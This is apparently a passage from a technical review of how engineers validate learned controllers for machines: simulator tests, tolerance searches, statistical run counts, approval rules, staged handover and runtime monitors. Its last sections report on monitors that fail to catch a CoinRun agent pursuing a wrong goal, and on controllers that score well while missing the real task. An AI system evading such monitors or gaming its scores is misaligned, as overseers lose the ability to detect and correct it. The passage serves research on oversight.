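They turned these conditions into a grid of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the manoeuvre, four switching speeds and three switching headings. They also varied the time of day and how long the simulation continued after the turn. Neither should affect the manoeuvre, so any difference would have pointed to a fault in the test. They ran each of the 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 combinations once in CARLA, a driving simulator.

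A trial had to meet two criteria:

- **Completion:** the heading changes by between 170 and 190 degrees while the policy is in control.
- **Recoverability:** throughout the last half second, the car turns at no more than 20 degrees per second, and it points no more than 15 degrees away from its direction of travel.

The training score did not include recoverability, so it could not distinguish a car that had settled from one that was still sliding.

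Only 215 trials, or 18.7 per cent, met the completion criterion. Of these, 20 failed on recoverability, leaving 195 accepted trials, or 16.9 per cent of the total. The car turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees, and too far in 271. The time of day and the extra running time made almost no difference.

Two of the varied quantities, the switching speed and heading, are part of the policy's own schedule, so the fall from 90 to 17 per cent does not measure how the policy would cope with ordinary changes on the road. Six of the twelve combinations of these settings never succeeded, while the best succeeded in 56.2 per cent of trials.

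Some of the failures may also be false alarms. No trial succeeded when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Real cars do not appear on the road in this way. When these trials are excluded, the best combination's success rate is 75 per cent. That is still well below 90 per cent, but the difference is much smaller than in the headline result.

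The success rate was highest in rain, at 22.6 per cent, even though friction was lowest there. It was 20.1 per cent in clear or cloudy weather and 4.9 per cent in fog. The cars in fog were already rolling slowly at the start, so fog may not have caused the low rate.

The results also depended on the criterion for success. The test software's own score allowed an error of 25 degrees and counted any turning after the policy had handed back control. Under that score 156 trials passed, but only 80 of them met the stricter criteria. The combination with the highest success rate under the software's score, 54.2 per cent, was one in which no car completed the turn under the policy's control. Those cars typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way.

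### Searching for the smallest change that breaks a requirement

A grid of test conditions becomes too large to run as engineers add conditions, and it can miss small regions where the controller fails. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose tolerance falsification, which searches directly for the smallest change to the system that makes a controller break a requirement. Small changes matter most because the real machine is more likely to differ from the simulator by a little than by a lot.

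The requirement needs a precise form. Signal temporal logic expresses conditions on measurements over time, using operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until". In one of their examples, a simulated car drives between two boundaries and must stay within them and below a speed limit. If y is its sideways position and v its speed, the requirement is

□( |y| < C₁ ∧ |v| < C₂ )

which means that at every moment, both conditions must hold. A time interval can limit an operator. The recoverability criterion for the J-turn, for example, is an "always" condition over the last half second.

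The logic also gives each run a number, called its robustness value, that measures how close the run came to breaking the requirement:

ρ = minₜ min( C₁ − |y(t)|, C₂ − |v(t)| )

Suppose the car must stay within 1 metre of the centre and under 2 metres per second, and at worst it strays 0.8 metres and reaches 1.5 metres per second. The margins are 0.2 and 0.5, so ρ is the smaller of the two, 0.2. A negative ρ means the car broke the requirement.

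Let δ₀ be the simulator's normal parameters and δ a changed set. For the car, the parameters scale its response to steering and speed commands. If Γ(δ) is the lowest robustness value of any run under δ, the task is to

minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0

The search has two layers. The upper layer chooses a set of parameters, and the lower layer searches for the worst run with them. The upper layer uses the result to choose the next sets, concentrating on small changes that break or nearly break the requirement.

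Zhang and colleagues also added a heuristic to guide the upper layer. It compares the worst run under the changed parameters with the worst run under the normal ones, on the assumption that a controller close to failure will behave less like it did in training. In the car example, two changes of similar size had nearly equal robustness values, 0.130 and 0.125. Similarity to the normal run was 0.900 for one and 0.995 for the other, so the search would favour the less similar one.

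The method was tested on six simulated systems and compared with existing tools that search for parameters and runs in a single layer. Each method was tried three times on each system, with up to 10,000 simulations each time. The table gives the size of the smallest change that broke the requirement, on a normalised scale.

| System | Single layer | Two layers | Two layers with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
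| Cart and pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search found a smaller change than the single-layer search wherever both produced a result. Adding the guide made the change even smaller in four systems but larger in two. For the car between boundaries, the guide also raised the number of violations found from 68 to 109.

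These numbers are upper limits on a controller's tolerance, because a longer search might find a smaller change that breaks the requirement. A search that finds no such change does not prove that the controller is safe.

The result also depends on whether engineers measure a change as a difference or a ratio. In the scalar system with b = 1, suppose x starts within 1 of the target and must stay within that range. A gain of 1.2 fails this requirement when b rises or falls by 0.83, and a gain of 0.7 fails when b falls by 0.71, so the higher gain seems more tolerant if changes are measured as differences. The lower gain seems more tolerant if they are measured as ratios. The higher gain fails when b is 1.83 times its expected value, while the lower gain still works when b is slightly less than a third of its expected value or slightly more than three times it.

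The search can vary only what the simulator represents, so it will not find a failure caused by a delay that nobody modelled.

### A second simulator, then real hardware

Testing a policy in a second simulator can show that it depends on peculiarities of the first. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which the same driver-assistance system performed differently in different simulators, and differently from all of them in reality. Some simulators also give different results when a test is repeated, so engineers need to run the test several times in each simulator before they can attribute a difference to the simulators.

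Comparing two simulators does not show which is right when they disagree, and they may agree only because both have the same fault. For example, both of Sorokin and colleagues' fusion simulators left out a suspected sensor offset.

The next step is to replace parts of the simulation with real equipment, and Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish several ways to do this. In software-in-the-loop testing, the actual control software runs against a simulated environment. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, physical equipment such as the control computer receives simulated sensor signals and sends commands to the simulated machine. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives among virtual traffic.

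Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal that the computer is too slow. If processing makes each reading one step late, the scalar controller with a gain of 1.2 will produce growing oscillations, which engineers can see without risking a machine. However, the test cannot reveal that the real motor is twice as strong as the simulated one, because the motor is still simulated.

The names of these arrangements do not show exactly which parts are real, so Lambertenghi and colleagues record this separately for the road, other road users, sensing, positioning, the vehicle's motion and the control computer. They also found that only 61 of the 235 studies combined different kinds of measurement, such as sensor accuracy and driving behaviour. Without both, it is hard to tell whether an error in a simulated camera image changes how the car drives.

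Supervised trials test the whole system with people present who can intervene. Chandra Shekar and colleagues used their simulation results to choose a low, relatively safe reverse speed, then performed two J-turns with an instrumented Mini Cooper in an empty car park.

| Measurement | First drive | Second drive | Average of accepted simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
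| Peak turning rate | 40.0°/s | 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
| Peak roll angle | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

The car completed the turn in both drives, as the simulator had predicted. The real car was slower, which explains much of the difference in turning rate. The simulated car had a much higher sideways acceleration but leaned only about a tenth as far. The difference in speed does not explain this, because a real car leans more when it corners harder. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

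They write that neither the simulated nor the real data alone would have revealed this defect. But the simulated data had an average sideways acceleration roughly twice what tyres could provide at the highest friction in the tests, which was about 9 metres per second squared. Comparing the average with this limit would have exposed a problem before anyone drove the car.

The mismatch weakens part of the simulated study, because the study used sideways acceleration and roll to reveal two of the four failures. The acceptance criteria are less directly affected because they use heading, turning rate and sliding angle. The real drives also covered only a setting in which the simulator predicted success. None of the simulator's 957 rejections was tested in a real drive, so it is unknown how many were false alarms.

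### Does the simulator rank policies correctly?

A simulator with inaccurate scores can still be useful if the policy with the better simulated score is also better in reality. To check this, engineers run several policies in both settings. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. If policy i scores xᵢ in reality and yᵢ in simulation, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

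r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

A correlation near 1 means the simulated and real scores rise together along a straight line, while a value near 0 means the simulated score is a poor guide to the real one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that this measure is unstable when the policies have similar real scores, and that it does not directly measure whether simulation ranks the policies correctly.

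Mean maximum rank violation measures a simulator's mistakes in ranking policies. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, each policy's violation is the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulator places on the wrong side of it. The metric is the average of these violations across all policies. It is zero when the simulator orders every pair correctly.

One policy can reverse the sign of the correlation between simulated and real scores, as in the drone races of Ferede and colleagues. For their five policies on the 3-inch drone, the correlation is −0.55 and the mean maximum rank violation is 47 points. Without the policy trained on a single set of parameters, which had the best simulated score and the worst real one, the correlation is +0.55 and the violation is 4 points.

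Results from robot arms vary widely. *DREAM* (2026), which tests policies in a simulated reconstruction of the real scene, reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks and no ranking errors, although its simulated success rates were too low. However, it ranked only three policies, and a random order of three is correct one time in six. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found much weaker correlations for a standard simulator, 0.65 for pushing a block and 0.24 for threading a rope, which is harder to simulate because it bends.

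High correlations of this kind may not carry over to controllers trained in simulation. The policies in *DREAM* learned from demonstrations on a real robot, so they had no chance to exploit the simulator's errors before the test. The drone policies did, because they had trained in the simulator that scored them.

### What regulators ask of simulators

Rules for automated driving now require manufacturers to demonstrate that their simulators are credible. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, with a shared method for validating such systems. According to the United Nations' official notification (2026), one of the new regulations will take effect in every country that is party to the underlying agreement, except those that object or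 give notice that they will not apply it.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft requires manufacturers to show that their simulators, track tests and road tests are credible. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. A proposed amendment from June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. rFpro, a simulation company, writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft also requires manufacturers to estimate numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results.

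A United Nations regulation on driver assistance, where a human driver remains responsible, already has an appendix of principles for judging the credibility of virtual toolchains.

In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the group drafting the new rules for automated driving systems explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This approach suits systems that differ too much for one standard test, but it makes the result depend on the quality of the manufacturer's evidence and of the people who assess it.

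*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) finds that five existing approaches to assessing simulators rely largely on what suppliers report about their own models and offer few ways to verify it independently. The approaches also assess models one at a time, although a complete simulator combines many models and their errors.

### Which checks would miss a wrong goal?

All six checks can miss a competent controller that has learned the wrong goal. Replay compares the simulator with the machine without testing the controller. Sensitivity analysis, held-out physical conditions, a second simulator and real control hardware may all leave the task unchanged, so a controller with the wrong goal can still score well. In CoinRun, an agent that has learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin would pass tests with stronger gravity or slower controls as long as the coin stayed at the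 right-hand end.

Even a supervised trial on the real machine can fail to reveal the problem. The scalar controller that learned to go to zero whatever its target will perform perfectly there until someone sets a nonzero target. Changing the target in any of the simulated tests would easily expose the fault.

The requirement must also describe the whole task. A parked car satisfies Zhang and colleagues' requirement for driving between boundaries, since it never crosses a boundary or exceeds the speed limit. A controller that had learned to stand still would therefore pass every test of tolerance, unless the car also had to reach the far end eventually.

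Engineers can also inspect the policy itself. Montana and colleagues trained a decision tree, a readable set of if-then rules, to imitate their cooling controller, and it chose the same action up to 97 per cent of the time. The tree and maps of the policy's actions showed that the controller would switch on all the heaters when the two sides of the loop had very different temperatures. This behaviour had never lowered the controller's score because the simulated physics kept the temperatures close together. Montana and colleagues consider it arguably harmless for that reason, but that assumes the simulator is right. If a fault in a real loop let the temperatures drift apart, the controller could add heat when it should be reducing it.

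## How much real-world evidence is enough, and what protects the machine afterwards?

Engineers can rarely run many trials on the real machine. For example, the controller that Xu and Tran trained on the detailed model kept the pole up in all five of its recorded runs, but a much worse controller could have done the same by luck.

### What a run of successes shows

If each run is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. A controller that succeeds 55 per cent of the time would pass five runs in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Five successes in five runs therefore show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate is above about 55 per cent. This confidence level means that testers who always calculate the lower limit this way will set it too high at most 5 per cent of the time.

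Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' formula for checking simulated runs is an approximation. The exact number of failure-free runs needed to show a success rate of at least R with confidence C comes from setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Quality Digest calls this the success run theorem. At 95 per cent confidence, it takes 59 runs without failure to show a success rate of at least 95 per cent, and 299 to show at least 99 per cent. The table extends the calculation to tests that allow some failures.

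| Success rate to show | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Before testing starts, engineers have to decide how many failures to allow. If they plan 59 runs, see one failure and extend the test to 93, they give an unreliable controller a second chance to pass. Applied to Kang and colleagues' legged robot, which landed nine of ten backflips, the same method supports a success rate above about 61 per cent.

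These figures hold only for the conditions that the runs sampled. Fifty-nine flights in calm air provide no evidence about how the controller handles wind. Even if engineers draw the conditions at random from normal use, they may miss a rare one. A condition that occurs in 1 per cent of runs has a 55 per cent chance of not appearing in any of 59 runs.

The runs may not be independent either. The racing drone in *SkyDreamer* flew 75 laps without a crash, but laps in the same flight share a battery, so they provide less evidence than 75 separate flights. If the laps were independent, they would support a success rate of at least 96 per cent per lap. Runs on one machine also share its peculiarities. The scalar controller with a gain of 1.2, for example, succeeds every time with the expected motor, so more runs on that machine would not reveal that it fails every time on a copy whose motor is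 twice as strong.

### Approving a landing controller

*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) calculates the probability that a controller is reliable enough. Jiang and Yang trained controllers to land a simulated vehicle in two dimensions, with random starting conditions, disturbances and sensor noise. A landing counted as safe only if the vehicle met limits on position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and tilt, and had both legs on the ground.

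The calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the engineers believe about the success rate p before testing. Jiang and Yang used a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S safe landings and F unsafe ones, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the updated distribution:

p | results ~ Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

This distribution is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. The approval probability q is the share of it at or above the required success rate, here 95 per cent. After each landing, the decision rule is:

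- Approve the controller if q is at least 0.95.
- Reject it if q is at most 0.05.
- Otherwise, continue testing.

The test runs for at least 30 landings and at most 100. With no failures, q equals 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹, so approval takes 58 landings, one fewer than in the classical calculation because of the prior. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) reviews both versions of the test. One failure raises the number to 92, and two raise it to 123, which exceeds the limit. Four failures in the first 30 landings lead to rejection.

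Jiang and Yang tested ten controllers saved at different stages of training with the PPO algorithm, and two trained with another algorithm, SAC. Of the twelve, they approved one, rejected nine and reached no decision on two. The table shows half the results.

| Controller and training steps | Safe landings | Approval probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2 million | 89.8% | 0.012 | Reject |
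| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 0.242 | Undecided |
| PPO, 8 million | 87.2% | 0.0005 | Reject |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 0.573 | Undecided |
| SAC, 1 million | 88.0% | 0.002 | Reject |
| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 0.965 | Approve |

The PPO controller with 10 million steps would have passed a simple comparison with the 95 per cent requirement, but its approval probability was only 57 per cent, because a somewhat worse controller could easily have produced the same results. The paper reports that the SAC controller was approved after 74 landings. A single pass through the rule can approve a controller only after 58 or 92 landings, so 74 may be an average over several passes.

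Controllers with a high reward were not always reliable. The PPO controllers' reward generally rose during training, but the proportion of safe landings fell from 94.1 to 87.2 per cent between 7 and 8 million steps. The reward accumulates for steady flight over the whole descent, whereas a safe landing must meet every limit at touchdown. A controller can therefore fly smoothly, receive a high reward and still land slightly too fast.

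Checking the results after every landing makes false approvals more likely. A controller with a true success rate just below 95 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of approval at 58 landings and a further 3 per cent at 92. If engineers tested twelve such controllers, they would have about a 62 per cent chance of approving at least one. Jiang and Yang did not measure how often their rule approves unreliable controllers. All their landings were simulated, so the approval applies only to the simulator. Engineers would need to count real landings to approve a controller for a real vehicle.

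### Adding simulated trials to a few real ones

Simulated trials can reduce the number of real ones needed if engineers also measure the simulator's error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. They run n trials on the real robot and repeat each one in simulation, with the same object in the same starting position. They also run N further trials in simulation alone. If Y is a real score and f a simulated one, the simplest version of their estimate is

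estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The second term, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's average error. If a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of the simulated trials, but its success rate is 15 percentage points lower on the real robot than in the matching simulations, the estimate is 65 per cent.

If N is large, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier. Suppose real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. The variance of their difference is

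Var(Y − f) = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

This is smaller than the variance of the real scores only if ρ is greater than 0.5. With a weaker correlation, the correction adds more uncertainty than the simulated trials remove. ρ is the correlation across trials of a single policy, so a simulator that ranks different policies correctly may still have a low ρ.

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies for a robot arm that picks up objects, with 60 paired trials in each test. For one policy, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for an equally precise result by more than 25 per cent. For the other, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was more than 20 per cent. When they left out the hardest of that policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulator could predict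 that this position was difficult, but not which objects would be difficult in the other three.

The guarantee requires the paired and additional trials to come from the same distribution. In these tests, Badithela and colleagues took the additional simulated objects from a different collection and filtered them to resemble the real objects, so the guarantee holds only approximately. Both policies had learned from demonstrations, not in a simulator.

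Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, tested a policy trained in simulation on a four-legged robot. Their method multiplies the simulated scores by a weight, which is close to zero when the simulator is uninformative. With the best weight, n paired trials and k additional simulated ones, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ²·k/(k + n)) · Var(Y)

In theory, adding data from a poor simulator cannot make the estimate less precise than using real trials alone. The walking robot was tested on how closely it followed speed commands, in 200 paired trials and 400 simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, so the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

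They then used 50 of the pairs to train a network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 paired trials would now be as informative as 200 real ones, but the 50 pairs used for training bring the total to 195. The variance fell by only 6 per cent.

The method worked much better for self-driving cars, whose simulator reconstructed recorded drives. The correlation was above 0.9, and the variance fell by 69 to 83 per cent. Luo and colleagues caution that their method estimates average performance, which can hide rare failures. Badithela and colleagues add that the method's confidence intervals are not guaranteed to be valid with few trials.

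### Testing as the results arrive

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators without pairing trials, and let engineers check the results at any time. The method treats testing as a series of bets against a proposed average score μ. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and chooses a stake λ before each real trial. If the trial scores y, the gambler's wealth M becomes

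Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ(yₜ − μ))

If μ is the true average, then the bets are fair and the gambler's wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Engineers can therefore reject μ at 95 per cent confidence as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The confidence interval spans the values they have not rejected.

The earlier figure of 59 runs is a special case. To show that a success rate is above 95 per cent, the gambler can bet the maximum on success, so each success multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95. The wealth passes 20 after 59 successes, but one failure reduces it to zero. If the gambler bets half as much, it takes 116 successes, but the gambler can recover from a failure.

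Chen and Weng use simulators only to choose the bets. The method gives more weight to simulators that predict the real results well, but only the real results change the gambler's wealth. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid.

In their tests, the intervals were about 52 per cent narrower on average than those of existing methods, and 10 per cent narrower with ten or fewer trials. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from simulating the robots. For two of the three real robots, the "simulators" were artificial distributions of scores with no model of the robot. For the third, a humanoid, three physics simulators performed about as well overall as a large set of artificial distributions.

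A machine may receive many new controllers over its lifetime, and each test adds to the risk of approving a bad one. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents a method called Dejavu that limits the total risk. Its basic schedule gives half of the allowed risk to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and so on. The sum never exceeds the allowed risk, however many tests follow.

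Dejavu also tests a new controller before it has ever run on the machine. It uses recordings of the current controller, which engineers already consider safe. Each recorded run has costs, such as 1 for every step above a speed limit. The method multiplies each cost by the ratio

Πᵢ π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)

taken over all the steps so far. Commands that the new controller would choose more often therefore count for more. The weighted average estimates what the new controller would cost on the same machine, without using the simulator. A betting test then decides whether that cost is low enough.

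This works only if the old controller varies its commands and the new one behaves similarly. If the new controller were 10 per cent more likely to choose each recorded command, the ratio would reach almost 14,000 after 100 steps, and a few runs would dominate the estimate. Dejavu caps the ratio, but if the true ratio exceeds the cap, the estimated cost may be too low. The guarantee also assumes the machine does not change, so wear could invalidate it.

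Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks in which both the training environment and the "real" one were simulated. Its controllers stayed within the cost limit on average and earned more reward than those of the other safe methods. On two of the tasks, it was allowed 10 million steps in the "real" environment, which would take about 28 hours of continuous running at 100 steps per second.

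### Handing over control in stages

Engineers can limit the damage from an unexpected failure by giving a controller little time or authority at first. At the DIII-D tokamak, Subbotin and colleagues let their learned policy take over partway through a plasma shot. They used the end of shots run for other experiments, so a failure would not spoil the earlier part. In the first test, a conventional controller kept stabilising the plasma's vertical position 20,000 times a second.

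In the next shot, they extended the policy's time in control from half a second to three seconds, longer than its training episodes. They also switched off the conventional vertical stabilisation during this shot, which had no visible effect on the policy's control. Removing one protection at a time makes it easier to find the cause if something goes wrong. The handover also needs preparation, because the policy starts with whatever plasma the conventional controller leaves. Subbotin and colleagues had therefore varied the starting coil currents in training.

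The US Air Force and DARPA, the military's research agency, took a similar approach with the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Shield AI, one of the developers, says in *Autonomy for the World* that its programs trained by reinforcement learning on millions of simulated dogfights a day. The first flights, in December 2022, used simulated opponents and weapons and carried a safety pilot who could take over. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

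The programme later flew dogfights against a crewed aircraft. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. The team also kept the aircraft's safety trips in place. A member of the programme told The Air Current that every test had therefore been no riskier than normal F-16 flying. DefenseScoop reports that in a later experiment the aircraft used live infrared sensor data to carry out 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights.

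A record without interventions has the same statistical limits as one without failures. For example, 20 dogfights without an intervention would show only that fewer than about 14 per cent of dogfights would need one, at 95 per cent confidence. The safety pilot and trips matter because no realistic number of test flights could rule out a rare failure.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor checks whether a running machine stays within its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the learned controller is approved to run. If the machine leaves that range, the monitor switches to a fallback controller, usually a simpler one that engineers trust more.

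The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. In the scalar system with b = 1 and a motor that cannot push harder than 1, no controller can bring x back once it exceeds 5. If the monitor checks x at every step and switches controllers when x passes a limit L, the learned controller might push as hard as possible in the wrong direction just before the switch, taking x from L to 1.2L + 1. To keep this below 5, L must be below 3.33. If switching takes one more step, L must be below 1.94, which leaves the learned controller a much smaller range to operate in.

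The fallback can be slow if it is robust. For example, a gain of 0.47 was stable for every motor strength from 0.5 to 2, with or without a delayed reading. It would suit emergencies but not everyday control. However, a fallback that uses the same faulty sensor as the learned controller may fail too.

Some monitors detect danger directly by checking position or speed against limits. Others look for unfamiliar data, which may give an earlier warning. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for comparing these detectors, describes two common types. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data. A large reconstruction error suggests that something has changed, but an autoencoder can miss a shift if it reconstructs the unfamiliar data well. An ensemble is a group of networks trained to predict the machine's next state, and their predictions tend to disagree more in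 unfamiliar conditions.

Whether readings resemble the training data is not a reliable guide to whether a controller will work. Xu and Tran's controller recovered from tilts beyond its training limit, so a monitor that switched at that limit would have interrupted a successful recovery. The machine can also change while each reading still looks normal. If the scalar motor is twice as strong as expected and the gain is 0.7, x goes from 1 to −0.2, which is an ordinary position. A monitor can detect the change only by comparing that position with the predicted 0.5.

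Engineers must also choose how large an error should trigger an alarm. Suppose a monitor makes 100 predictions per second, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. Suppose also that a fault shifts the average error by 3σ. The table compares three alarm rules.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One error above 3σ | 3.7 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
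| One error above 5σ | 4.8 hours | 0.44 seconds |
| Three errors in a row above 3σ | 141 hours | 0.14 seconds |

Raising the limit from 3σ to 5σ prevents most false alarms but delays detection. Waiting for three errors in a row produces fewer false alarms than the 5σ rule and a shorter delay. However, this advantage depends on the errors being independent. If sensor noise persists from one reading to the next, false alarms will be much more common than in the table.

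*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that also looks for consecutive unfamiliar observations, and combines them with a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its next actions. Engineers calibrate the monitor on a few successful runs, so they do not need examples of failure. This suits machines that are expensive to break, but engineers cannot tell from successful runs alone how many failures the monitor will miss.

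### When a wrong goal looks familiar

Monitors of this kind can miss a controller that competently pursues the wrong goal. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests of several detectors on the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. At each step, a detector could request help from a mentor, who then controlled the character for the rest of the level. The tests compared how much each detector improved the score for a given number of requests.

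Neither ensembles nor SVDD, a method that learns a boundary around familiar data, did better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were much simpler. One requested help when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. The other requested help with a fixed small probability at every step, regardless of what was happening in the game.

The fixed-probability method works because an agent that misses the coin usually spends longer in the level. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of requesting help at each step, it has a 39 per cent chance of doing so within 50 steps and an 87 per cent chance within 200. Plaut points out that the method works only because running past the coin does no harm in CoinRun. On a machine where the wrong goal causes damage immediately, the request could come too late. Even the best methods had only moderate success.

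Plaut suggests that the sophisticated detectors failed because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those they usually have to detect. An earlier version of the study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Plaut, 2024), found that detectors based on the agent's internal state triggered requests for help only after the agent had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, so a detector relying on it could not detect that the coin had moved.

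Engineers can often measure a machine controller's progress towards its goal separately. The scalar controller that always drives x to zero, whatever its target, produces only familiar positions and predictable movements, so a detector of unfamiliar data might never raise an alarm. Checking whether x has reached the target after a few steps would reveal the fault.
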